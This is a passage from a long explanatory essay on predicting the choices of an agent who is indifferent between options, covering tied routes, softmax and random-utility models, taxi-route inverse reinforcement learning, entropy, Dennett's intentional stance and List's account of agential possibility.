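| 7 | 40 | 1/128 | 31.25% | 57.1% |

The difference matters if the friend wants to meet her halfway, at the corner two blocks east and two blocks north of her start. She can reach that corner in six ways and finish her trip from there in six ways, so 36 of the 70 routes pass through it. If all routes are equally likely, he will meet her about 51% of the time. If she tosses coins, she needs exactly two heads in her first four tosses to reach that corner, so he will meet her 37.5% of the time.

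Her indifference is no reason to prefer either forecast. She doesn't care which of the 70 routes she takes, or which way she turns at a corner where both directions remain open. If indifference implied equal probabilities, all the routes would have to be equally likely, and so would both directions at every such corner, but these conditions can't both hold. After one block east, for example, she has three blocks east and four north still to go. Of the 35 ways to finish, 15 continue east, so if all the routes were equally likely, she would go east with probability 15/35 = 3/7, not 1/2.

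### Costs and noise

The friend may also want to allow for mistakes, such as an occasional detour. A common way to do this is the softmax rule, which gives every option some probability but gives cheaper options more. If option i costs c_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(−c_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−c_j/T)

exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. T is the amount of noise in the agent's behaviour, in the same units as cost. The top line gives each option a weight that shrinks as its cost rises. Dividing by the sum of all the weights makes the probabilities add up to 1.

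Suppose three routes cost 10, 10 and 11. Only the differences between the costs matter, so we can subtract 10 from each. At T = 1, the first two routes each have weight exp(0) = 1, and the third has weight exp(−1), which is about 0.37. The weights add up to about 2.37, so the probabilities are about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. At T = 0.1, the third weight falls to exp(−10), or about 0.00005, and the probabilities are almost exactly 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

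Less noise therefore lets the friend rule out the worse route but doesn't help him decide between the two tied routes. In a near tie, reducing the noise enough makes the better route almost certain to be chosen. If two routes cost 10 and 10.1, the cheaper one has a probability of 0.52 at T = 1, 0.73 at T = 0.1, and more than 0.9999 at T = 0.01. If both cost exactly 10, each has a probability of 0.5 however small T is.

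A predictor can estimate the noise by watching the agent. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that watches a simulated agent in eight short scenes and works out what it likes and how directly it heads for its goals. The program uses the softmax rule with 1/T in place of T, so an infinite value means that the agent always takes a best action, and zero means that it acts completely at random. In tests of the agent's preferences, the program compared a scene that fitted the earlier ones with one that didn't, and it found the fitting scene more plausible in 99.7% of pairs. A friend who learned about the walker in the same way could become very sure that she won't take a detour, but still wouldn't know which of the 70 remaining routes she will take.

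The formula splits probability equally between tied options because it gives every option the same prior weight. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use a more general version in which the prior weights can differ. These weights describe what the agent would do if costs had no influence on her, so they can represent a habit. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the routes that cost 10, 10 and 11. At T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. As T approaches zero, they approach 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The first route is three times as likely as the second at any level of noise, because their equal costs cancel out and leave only the prior weights.

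The spread of a softmax forecast doesn't have to represent mistakes. Ortega and Lee derive the softmax rule for an agent who starts from prior weights on her options and has limited resources for improving on them. They also show that she would choose with the same probabilities if she were planning against an imaginary opponent who could reduce the value of her options, but whose penalty for doing so rose steeply with the size of the reduction.

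### Hidden variation

Economists and transport researchers often get these probabilities from a random-utility model, in which the agent never faces a tie. The model divides the value of each option into a part that the researcher can measure and a hidden part, ε, that varies between people or from day to day:

U_i = −c_i + ε_i

The agent always takes the option with the highest total, U. Suppose two routes both cost 10, and this morning their hidden parts are 0.3 and −0.2. The totals are −9.7 and −10.2, so the agent takes the first route. Tomorrow the second route may have the higher total. If the hidden parts vary continuously and independently of each other, the probability that two totals are exactly equal is zero.

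A researcher can work out how often each option will have the highest total without seeing the hidden parts. The softmax rule gives these frequencies exactly if the hidden parts are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and T sets the curve's width. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) applies this approach to drivers in a large Brazilian city, allowing for road features that the researchers couldn't observe.

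The hidden part may be something the walker values, such as quiet streets, in which case the routes were never tied. It may instead be only a tie-breaker, such as the sound of a busker, and calling it "utility" is then misleading. A record of her routes may fit both interpretations equally well, so the success of a random-utility model isn't evidence that people never face ties.

Even in these models, options with equal measured costs are equally likely only if their hidden parts follow the same distribution. If people usually prefer the sunny side of the street, the hidden part of the sunny route's value will tend to be higher, and the forecast should give that route more than an equal share of the probability.

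### Red buses and blue buses

Suppose a commuter can drive to work or take a red bus, and the two are equally good for her. The softmax rule gives each a probability of 1/2. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, and she doesn't care about the colour. The rule now counts three equally good options and gives each 1/3, so the repainting has lowered the predicted probability that she drives from 1/2 to 1/3. A more sensible forecast would be 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each colour of bus.

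The rule goes wrong because it treats the hidden parts of the two buses as independent. If she feels like taking a bus this morning, she will feel like it whatever colour the bus is. Giving both buses the same hidden part corrects this, and the car keeps its probability of 1/2. But the red and blue buses then always have the same total, so the hidden variation no longer breaks the tie between them, and the researcher needs something else to predict the colour.

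Many routes on a road map are near-duplicates that share most of their streets. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 start along the same road and separate later, while route 3 goes another way from the start. If the driver is equally likely to take either road at each junction, route 3 has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a fault, because equally good routes get different probabilities and the forecast changes for the return trip. Their model gives each route a probability of 1/3.

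The bus example supports the opposite answer in some cases. If routes 1 and 2 separate only to pass on different sides of a small park, they are almost the same route, so giving them 25% each and the third route 50% seems about right. If they separate after a few metres and don't meet again until B, giving each of the three routes 1/3 seems more reasonable.

The path-size logit is a widely used compromise that multiplies each route's softmax weight by κᵇ (Zhao and Liang, 2022, *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*). κ is 1 for a route that shares no roads with the others, and lower for routes that share more. The exponent b sets the strength of the correction, and researchers estimate it from data. In the usual version, each stretch of road in a route adds to κ its share of the route's length, divided by the number of routes that use it.

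With b = 1 and equal costs, the probabilities are proportional to κ. The two buses share their whole journey, so each has κ = 1/2, and the car has κ = 1. The car's probability is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2, as it should be. If routes 1 and 2 share half their length, each has κ = 3/4. Route 3 then has a probability of 0.4, and the other two have 0.3 each.

The correction greatly changes the probabilities of the walker's 70 routes, which overlap heavily near the middle of the grid. With b = 1, the route that goes east four times and then north has a probability of about 1/15, because few other routes use its outer streets. That is much closer to the coin forecast of 1/16 than to 1/70. But this agreement doesn't show that she is likely to follow either forecast, since neither uses information about her habits.

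### Predicting taxi drivers' routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 25 taxi drivers, whose movements around Pittsburgh they recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded those that were too short, too noisy or went in circles. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. For each test trip, they gave the model the start and destination, and it predicted the route between them.

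The researchers represented the drivers' preferences as costs. They assumed that each road has a cost that depends on features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, and that turns have costs too. The model learned these costs from the routes the drivers took, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning.

The model learned them by matching totals. If the drivers covered 136 miles of motorway and crossed 12 bridges, the model's forecasts for the same trips had to include the same amounts on average. Many forecasts match these totals, including an implausible one in which a single driver circles on the motorway for 136 miles and everyone else avoids it. Ziebart and colleagues chose among them using the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast leaves the predictor, so the principle selects the forecast that spreads probability as evenly as the totals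 allow. The result is a softmax rule over whole routes, which makes routes of equal cost equally likely. This is close to the friend's argument for 1/70, except that the model first learns from the data which routes cost the same.

The model's most likely route covered at least 90% of the driver's actual distance on 53.0% of the test trips. The fastest route did so on 43.1%. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same drivers, added the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports to the model, and the figure rose to 61.0%. This version was also trained on 80% of the trips, so the extra information may not account for all of the improvement.

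*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a later model trained on far more data, about 110 million trips. It predicted the whole route exactly for 49.6% of car journeys worldwide. A simpler method, which looked for the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, did so for 42.8%.

| Test | Fastest route | Learned model |
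|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh taxis, at least 90% of the distance right (Ziebart and colleagues) | 43.1% | 53.0% |
| Same drivers, with traffic and time of day (Ziebart and colleagues) | 44.0% | 61.0% |
| Cars worldwide, whole route exactly right (*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*) | 38.9% | 49.6% |

The last row uses a stricter test, so it doesn't show that the Google model was worse than the other two.

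Predicting a single turn is much easier than predicting a whole route. The model with traffic reports correctly predicted 93.2% of turns at junctions when it knew the destination, compared with 46.4% for random guessing. But if a route has ten such junctions and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting every turn correctly is 0.932¹⁰, or about 49%.

These studies also give some evidence on whether to assign probabilities to whole routes or to individual turns. On the Pittsburgh trips, the whole-route model did slightly better than the turn-by-turn model, predicting 53.0% of routes at least 90% right against 50.4%. The Google researchers found hardly any difference. In nine test cities, their best whole-route model predicted 50.1% of car journeys exactly, and their best turn-by-turn model predicted 49.9%. For mopeds and scooters, the turn-by-turn model did slightly better, with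 55.5% against 54.9%. For both kinds of vehicle, a mixture of the two did very slightly better than either alone. The researchers suggest that people may consider every route for the next part of a journey and only estimate the rest.

None of these figures measures how well the friend would do, because he knows the walker's reasons, while the models had to infer the drivers' reasons from their behaviour. Many of the wrong predictions probably involved preferences missing from the models. Before building their model, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose between seven routes for a familiar journey. No more than eight students preferred the same route, and 15 changed their choice depending on things like rush hour or snow. A friend who knew what each student wanted could have predicted many of these differences.

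The success rate of a model's best guess also doesn't show whether the model divides probability correctly between tied routes. If two routes are tied and people take each half the time, guessing either one will be right half the time. To check the probabilities, researchers need many trips between the same two places. Zhao and Liang found 59 taxi trips between one pair of places in Shanghai, and these trips followed 12 different routes. Some of the models they tested considered only the five shortest routes, so they couldn't have predicted all 12. The model they recommend had no such limit, and the routes it generated were spread out much like the real ones. But this comparison can't show whether the drivers were indifferent, because different drivers may have preferred different routes.

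### Planning for the worst route

A predictor who has to act on his forecast may not need probabilities, because he can plan for whichever tied option would be worst for him. Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) do this in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, where a planner pays an agent to reach a target. In one example, the agent can stay where it is, which is worth 0 to it, or move to the target, which is worth −1. If the planner offers exactly 1 for moving, the two options tie. Savas and colleagues assume that the agent will then stay put, so the planner has to offer slightly more than 1.

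There is no cheapest offer that works, because for any amount above 1 there is a smaller amount that is still above 1. Savas and colleagues therefore settle for an offer within a small chosen margin of the lower limit. The extra payment breaks the tie, as the walker's coin did.

In another example, the agent can try to reach the target in two ways, and the planner pays 2 for each attempt. The first way always succeeds, while the second succeeds half the time, so it takes two attempts on average. The agent considers only its immediate reward, which is the same for both, so it is indifferent between them. The planner would prefer the first way, which costs 2, but has to budget for the second, which costs 4 on average.

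The agent in these examples isn't trying to thwart the planner. Savas and colleagues assume the worst as a precaution, but this would usually predict an indifferent agent's choice poorly, and it can make the planner too cautious. Suppose the friend wants to buy the walker a present without her seeing him. The nearest shop is ten minutes away, at the corner four blocks east of where she starts, and only one of her 70 routes passes it. Another shop is 50 minutes away, and she never goes there. He would find being seen as bad as walking an extra 190 minutes.

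If he plans for the worst, he compares 200 minutes with 50 and makes the longer trip. If he thinks all her routes are equally likely, the nearby shop takes an expected 10 + 190/70 minutes, or about 13. If he thinks she tosses a coin at each corner, it takes an expected 10 + 190/16 minutes, or about 22. He doesn't have to decide which of these two forecasts is right, because both put the probability that she passes the nearby shop below 40/190, or about 21%, and the longer trip is worth making only above that. But if he has seen her take the route past the nearby shop every morning for a month, he should make the longer trip.

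## Predicting the result and predicting the route

The walker's friend can't tell whether she will pass the shop where he is buying her present, but he is almost certain which corner she will end up at. How predictable she is therefore depends on what he is trying to predict and what he knows about her. He may want to know her whole route, the corner she reaches halfway, or only her destination. He may know only her goals, or he may also know her habits, the sunlight and the state of her brain. Removing detail from the question never makes him more uncertain, but removing detail from his evidence leaves him, on average, at least as uncertain as before.

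### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from a 1948 paper by Claude Shannon, the engineer who built one of the guessing machines described earlier. Scarlett (2022), in *Information Measures*, starts with a single event. Learning that something with probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits of information. That is 0 bits for something certain, 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads, and 3 bits for something with a probability of 1/8. The entropy of a forecast is the average of these amounts, weighted by probability:

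H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

Y is whatever the friend wants to predict, and the sum covers every value it could have. If all N possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, the highest it can be for N possibilities. So if the walker's 70 routes are equally likely, the entropy of her route is log₂ 70, or about 6.13 bits. This is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the friend would need to ask to find out her route, if each answer ruled out half of the remaining routes.

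If she instead tosses a coin at each corner where both directions remain open, each toss provides 1 bit, so the entropy is the average number of tosses, about 5.81.

Conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average after the friend has learned X.

### Asking for less detail

Let f be any rule that turns a detailed description of an event into a less detailed one. For example, f might take a whole route and give only the corner the walker reaches after four blocks. Then, whatever evidence X the friend has,

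H(f(Y)|X) ≤ H(Y|X)

Anyone who knows the route can work out the corner, so the uncertainty about the route is the uncertainty about the corner plus whatever uncertainty about the route would remain after learning the corner. With equally likely routes, these two parts are 1.64 and 4.49 bits, which add up to 6.13. The second part can't be negative, so the uncertainty about the corner can't be greater than the uncertainty about the route.

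| What the friend wants to predict | All 70 routes equally likely | Coin tossed at each open corner |
|---|---|---|
| Her whole route | 6.13 bits | 5.81 bits |
| The corner she reaches after four blocks | 1.64 bits | 2.03 bits |
| Her destination | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The coin makes her route easier to predict but makes it harder to predict which corner she reaches halfway, because the five corners she could be at by then are closer to equally likely.

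A predictor can always reduce his uncertainty by being vague. He could be certain that the walker will end up somewhere on Earth, but that prediction would be useless. Predicting her destination is more informative because the prediction could easily have been wrong. Suppose a stranger knows only that she will make eight one-block moves, and treats all 65,536 possible walks as equally likely. His uncertainty is 16 bits, and since only 70 of these walks end at her corner, he gives that destination a probability of about 1 in 936. Learning her goal would remove 9.87 of the 16 bits, leaving 6.13 bits of uncertainty from the tie among the 70 routes.

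### Knowing less detail

Now let g be a rule that makes the evidence less detailed. For example, the friend might know the walker's goals but not whether the busker is playing near the bridge. The rule for evidence goes the other way:

H(Y|g(X)) ≥ H(Y|X)

Suppose, as before, that the busker plays on half of all evenings, and that she takes the north bridge on nine in ten evenings when he plays and on five in ten when he doesn't. A friend who knows whether the busker is playing has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her choice on evenings with music and 1 bit on evenings without, or about 0.73 bits on average. A friend who doesn't know whether he is playing knows only that she goes north on seven evenings in ten, so his uncertainty is 0.88 bits.

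Someone with the detailed evidence also has the summary, so he can make any forecast the summary supports. The extra detail may improve that forecast or be irrelevant, but on average it can't add to his uncertainty. This assumes he draws the right conclusions from his evidence, and a real person may fail to do so when there is too much to think about.

The words "on average" are needed because a particular fact can make a predictor less certain. On an evening without music, the friend who knows about the busker has 1 bit of uncertainty, more than the 0.88 bits he would have if he knew nothing. Scarlett makes the same point with an abstract example. The better-informed friend isn't worse off, because the bridges really are equally likely on those evenings.

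Predicting from goals usually means predicting a less detailed event from less detailed evidence, so it can leave a predictor either more or less certain. If physics is deterministic, the complete physical state of the walker and her surroundings leaves no uncertainty about her route. A friend who knows only her goals has no uncertainty about her destination, but he has up to 2.32 bits, depending on her habits, about which corner she reaches after four blocks, even though the corner is a less detailed prediction than the route. If physics is not deterministic and the complete state leaves two routes equally likely, someone who knows that state has 1 bit of uncertainty about her route, so he is less certain of it than the friend is of her destination.

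Nobody knows an agent's complete state, and the physical evidence available may help very little. If the 60% accuracy in Soon's experiment applied to every button press, the brain scans would reduce the uncertainty about left or right from 1 bit to about 0.97 bits.

### Dennett's intentional stance

*True Believers*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), describes several strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the "physical stance" works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. Someone who takes the "design stance" assumes that it will work as its designer intended. For example, most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

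A predictor who takes the "intentional stance" treats the thing as a rational agent. He works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants given what it believes. The walker's friend does the last step whenever he reasons from her goals to her 70 routes. He already knows her beliefs, whereas Dennett's predictor has to work them out. Dennett's rule is to assume that people believe the truths that matter to them and that they have had a chance to learn. If the walker passed a sign about roadworks this morning, she probably knows about the roadworks.

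Dennett admits that this strategy is bad at predicting details. It can't predict which shares a trader will buy and sell or exactly what a politician will say in a speech. But someone using it may be very confident that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions. Dennett thinks the strategy works so well partly because it ignores the details, which lets people build one prediction on another. For example, if the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid Soviet agent, we could predict a chain of events that nobody could calculate from physics: the president would meet the cabinet, journalists would report it, editors would comment, and readers would write to the editors.

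He develops an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians know physics so well that they can predict the motion of every particle on Wall Street. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, they predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords without attributing beliefs or desires to him. Does this mean that people seem to have beliefs only to observers who are bad at physics?

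Dennett replies that the Martians may predict every particle correctly and still miss a real pattern, which is that countless different movements would all amount to ordering 500 shares. The broker could have dialled with another finger or used different words, and someone else could have placed the order for him, without changing what happened next in the market.

In terms of entropy, the Martians have no uncertainty about either the movements or the order, but they lack the rule f that groups the movements together. Even if they worked out what would have happened after each alternative movement, and found that the market did the same thing every time, they would have an endless list of cases and would still need the idea of an order to see what the cases had in common. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that we should talk of beliefs and wants only where they bring together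 episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and repeats that her husband will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to buy some wine on the way. A human listener predicts that a car will soon stop outside the house and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate everything that happens on the journey, including the car braking at a junction to avoid a collision. He can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

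The contest shows how little evidence a predictor may need if he is predicting only the result. But the human's prediction is riskier than the Martian's, as Dennett says, because the car might break down. The contest therefore doesn't show that goals are a better guide than physics for someone who can do both calculations.

The main reason to predict from goals is often that it takes less work, which entropy doesn't measure. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell is off. Anyone who knows the state of the whole grid can therefore predict every later state exactly. In principle, someone could arrange around ten trillion cells to work as a chess-playing computer.

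Predicting this computer's next move from the rule would require following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Treating the pattern as a chess player and looking for a good move avoids nearly all of that work. The prediction is less certain than one made from the rule, because the program may play badly, two moves may be equally good, or a stray group of cells may drift in and break the machine.

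How much accuracy to give up depends on the predictor's purpose. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to calculate much more. Jones may get just as rich, because he has time to place more bets. The walker's friend faces a similar choice about whether to check on the busker. Finding out whether he is playing would remove about 0.15 bits of uncertainty on average, which may not be worth a trip to the bridge.

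### The drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, gives an example much like the walker's. A friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether she will turn left, turn right or go straight at the next junction, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. He could have predicted this before getting into the car, even without knowing where in the city they would start.

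He does need to know that the driver wants him to catch his flight, and that she plans well enough and knows the city well enough to get him there. He doesn't need to know the city himself, or exactly what she knows about it.

Perhaps only one route avoids the traffic, and the driver's passenger can't predict it because he has never seen a map. Suppose 64 routes seem equally likely to him, so he has 6 bits of uncertainty. If he then learns the streets, the traffic and everything the driver cares about, he may find that four routes are tied for best. That removes 4 bits. The other 2 bits come from the tie, like the uncertainty of the walker's friend, and learning more about the driver's reasons won't remove them.

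Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that the same is true of a pinball. Nobody can predict how it will bounce, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't aiming at anything. One answer in the discussion is that someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out from those odds alone that the ball will reach the hole. To predict the result of a chess game, in contrast, it helps to know that the player is trying to win.

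Knowing the walker's goal helps her friend predict where she will end up, but not her first few moves. Suppose a stranger starts from the same corner and tosses a coin before each of eight moves, going east on heads and north on tails. If the walker also tosses a coin whenever both directions remain open, her friend would give both of them the same odds for each of the first four moves. But he is sure that she will reach her corner, while the stranger will reach it only with exactly four heads in eight tosses, a probability of 70/256, or about 27%. The odds for their moves differ only later, because the walker stops going east or north once she has gone far enough in that direction.

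Another reader compared the driver with a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The heating keeps the temperature steady by responding to these changes. Similarly, if roadworks close a street, the walker will still reach her corner by going round them, even if she has to walk away from it for a block, whereas a pinball stuck behind an obstacle stays there.

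### Players who are better than the predictor

A chess player's moves can also be hard to predict when the result isn't, but usually for a different reason. Yudkowsky considers a game between the world champion Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. Both are so much better than he is that he would guess the same move for either of them in any position, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

Arbital's article *Vingean uncertainty* explains why he couldn't predict the moves. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves himself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must sometimes fail to predict it. Becoming a better player would reduce this uncertainty, but becoming better at finding routes wouldn't help the walker's friend predict the walker's route, because he already knows all 70 of the shortest ones.

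Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, a human opponent writes down how likely he thinks Deep Blue is to make each move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. He therefore gives the same odds for the next move whichever program he is playing, but he expects a much harder game from Deep Blue. If he could work out every way the game might go, his forecasts would have to reflect this difference. But no one can do that for chess, so he must rely on knowing that Deep Blue is good at winning.

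A surprising move also means different things depending on which program makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought very unlikely, the move is probably better than he realized, and he should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder. When the walker takes a route that her friend thought unlikely, he should be just as confident as before that she will arrive, and no more impressed by her planning. He may have learned only something about her habits.

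Arbital leaves out exact ties because it considers them unlikely when a program searches deeply and gives each position a finely graded score. But chess programs do sometimes give two moves the same score. According to *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), the program then treats whichever move comes first in its list as the best. *When Is a Law Natural* (2012) explains that the program orders this list by scoring the moves again in each round of its search, looking further ahead each time. One move overtakes another only if its new score is higher, so tied moves stay in the same order. To predict which of two tied moves the program will put first, it is therefore more useful to know how it sorts its list than to be a stronger player than the program.

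The order of the list may still contain some information about chess, since the move in front may have looked better in an earlier round. A person who doesn't look as far ahead as the program may prefer that move for the same reason, even though the program rates the two moves equally.

Researchers who compare people's moves with a program's also have to decide how closely the moves must match. *Four Data Science Curveballs* lists two measures: how often a player makes the first move in the program's list, and how often she makes either that move or one with the same value. The second measure treats tied moves as a single event, so it can't be lower than the first. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* adds that agreement with the program means less when one move is clearly best than when many are nearly equal. That makes sense because most good players would find a move that stands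 out.

A simple game can show the difference between unpredictability that comes from skill and unpredictability that comes from ties. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a perfect player can do no better than draw against them. No opponent can be unpredictable to such a person by being more skilful. But two perfect players will draw whichever of the nine squares the first player starts with. If she cares only about the result, all nine squares are tied, and her opponent can predict the draw but not her first move.

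### When the goal is a poor guide

Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is, not whether it is right. If the friend is certain that the walker is going to the office but she is going to the library, his forecast of her destination has zero entropy and is wrong. Dennett's method makes this mistake more likely when the person being predicted has unusual aims, because it starts from the desires she ought to have and assumes unusual ones only if there is a special explanation.

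When people are asked what they want, they often have to give a more precise answer than they have thought out. Dennett jokes about a customer who orders baked beans and is asked by the waiter, "How many?" If the friend asks the walker which route she will take, she may say "by the river" just to give him an answer. Dennett adds that someone who has declared a wish then has an interest in getting exactly that, because she wants to keep her word. So asking the walker can make her route predictable, even though she was indifferent before.

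A predictor can also be right about the goal and wrong about the agent's ability. If the driver doesn't know about a closed road and has left no time for a detour, her passenger will miss his flight however much she wants him to catch it. Small mistakes matter much less if the agent can correct them. Suppose the walker follows a memorised list of eight moves and has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong. If she never checks where she is, and her mistakes don't cancel out, she reaches her corner with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%. If she notices her mistakes and corrects them, she will almost always get there, though she may have to walk further.

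Dennett thinks some failures of rationality are more serious because they leave no fact about what the person believes. If someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving herself, two accounts of her mind may predict her behaviour equally well, and there may be no further evidence that would show which is right. It is then no longer clear what it means for the friend to assume that he knows all her beliefs and goals.

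Even if the agent is competent and the friend knows her goals, he may need to predict something that those goals don't settle. He can use them to predict a result with certainty only if every option in her maximal set leads to that result. All 70 routes end at the same corner, but they pass different houses, and someone may care which ones. Likewise, the stockbroker's order has the same effect on the market whether he whispers or shouts it, but shouting may wake a colleague asleep in the next room.

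Suppose workmen have laid wet cement at the corner where the walker's friend hoped to meet her halfway. The walker hasn't heard about it, and the foreman wants to know whether she will walk through it. Knowing her destination hardly helps him answer even this yes-or-no question. Of her 70 routes, 36 go through that corner, so if all are equally likely, his uncertainty is almost exactly 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If she tosses a coin at each open corner, it is about 0.95 bits. But if he puts up a sign that she will see before she sets out, and she would rather not spoil the cement, those 36 routes are no longer among her best options. He can then expect her to avoid the cement, though he still can't predict which of the other 34 routes she will take.

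## Whether an action can be open for the agent and fixed in physics

The friend doesn't know which of the 34 routes around the wet cement the walker will take. But if physics is deterministic, its laws and the complete physical state of the walker and her surroundings allow only one. Were the other 33 ever possible for her, or did they only seem possible to someone who knew too little? The philosopher Christian List argues in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012) that several actions can be possible for a person even when physics allows only one future.

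### List's model

List argues that more than one action can be possible for an agent even if determinism is true. He is responding to a common argument that free will requires more than one possible action, determinism implies that only one is possible, and so nobody has free will if determinism is true. He accepts the first premise but rejects the second. Determinism implies that only one future is physically possible. It follows that the agent has only one possible action if we also assume that an agent can't have more possibilities than there are physical ones, and List thinks this assumption is false.

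Suppose the walker stops to buy soup and sees two tins that she likes equally. Countless arrangements of the particles in her brain and surroundings would fit this description, but two, s1 and s2, are enough to show how the argument works.

| Physical state | Description at the level of agency | What the laws of physics lead to |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | She wants soup and sees two equal tins | She takes the left tin |
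| s2 | She wants soup and sees two equal tins | She takes the right tin |

Each physical state has only one future. But the state in the middle column fits both s1 and s2, so it can continue either way. List calls a state described like this an agential state, and says taking the left tin and taking the right tin are both "agentially possible".

The model relies on two assumptions. One is that people can't differ at the level of agency without also differing physically, which philosophers call supervenience. The other is that different physical states can give rise to the same agential state, which they call multiple realisability.

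List's general definition compares histories, where a history is the series of states the world passes through. Physics is deterministic if no two physically possible histories are the same up to some moment and different afterwards. We can turn each physical history into an agential one by replacing every physical state with the agential state it gives rise to. An action is agentially possible at a moment if the agent performs it in at least one agential history that matches the actual one up to that moment. In the soup example, two agential histories match until she reaches for a tin and then diverge, although no two physical histories do.

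Several actions can be agentially possible even when the agent doesn't like them equally. The walker could also buy a soup she likes less, or leave without any, because List allows that people sometimes act against their preferences. The friend's predictions include fewer actions than are agentially possible, because he assumes that she is rational.

### What "she could have taken the other tin" means

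Many philosophers have tried to reconcile free will with determinism by giving "could" a weaker meaning. On one account, the walker could have taken the right tin if she would have succeeded had she tried. This can easily be true in a deterministic world, but List thinks the condition is too weak. Someone with a deep obsession may be unable even to try anything else, yet still meet the condition because she would succeed if she tried.

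Another account appeals to a person's dispositions. List's counterexample is a pianist who generally plays a certain Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She still has the general disposition to play well, but she can do little to play better at that moment. List therefore wants the stronger claim that taking the other tin was possible for the walker then and there.

List finds support in the work of the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who held that "can" always means "can, in view of" something, which speakers often leave unstated. A traveller in London can get to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of her budget. Similarly, the walker could have taken the right tin in view of her capacities as an agent, but not in view of the complete physical state of the world. According to List, people who ask what someone could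 have done normally have that person's capacities in mind.

### Do theories of behaviour need real options?

So far the model shows only that an incomplete description can fit two futures. "She is in a shop" is also an incomplete description, and it fits even more. List therefore has to explain why the agential description should settle what is possible for her. His explanation has four steps:

1. Our best guide to what is real in any domain is the best scientific theory of that domain. Physicists' theories are our reason for believing in electrons, for example.
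2. Our best theories of human behaviour explain what people do by their beliefs, desires and choices. Nobody could explain why a taxi driver takes passengers where they ask to go by tracking particles.
3. These theories assume that people often have several options.
4. So we should accept that people really do have several options.

In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) adds that explanations of actions usually compare alternatives. We explain why someone kept an appointment rather than missing it, and he thinks there would be nothing to explain if she couldn't have missed it. He also notes that adding or removing an option the person wouldn't have taken can change a prediction. Suppose the walker is about to take the tin on the right. If someone removes the left one first, she will still take the right one, but her friend can now predict that.

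But the theories probably don't need options that are really open. In his Gifford lecture *Fourth Lecture. Determinism and Mind*, Anthony Kenny recalls an old example of a man who stays in a room because he wants to, without knowing that the door is locked. We can explain why he stayed by saying that he preferred staying to leaving, even though he couldn't have left. The explanation requires only that he thought he could leave. Cyr and Gilley (2025) similarly object in *No Easy Compatibilism* that psychology and decision theory need options to be possible for all anyone knows, not genuinely possible.

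List thinks it is simpler to take the theories literally. He could add that an agential state includes the person's surroundings, so a full description would mention the lock and rule out leaving, but nothing in it would rule out taking the right-hand tin. This is a fair answer to the locked door, but it relies on the description of the room to separate real options from imagined ones, because the way we explain choices doesn't do that by itself.

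### Is the openness only ignorance?

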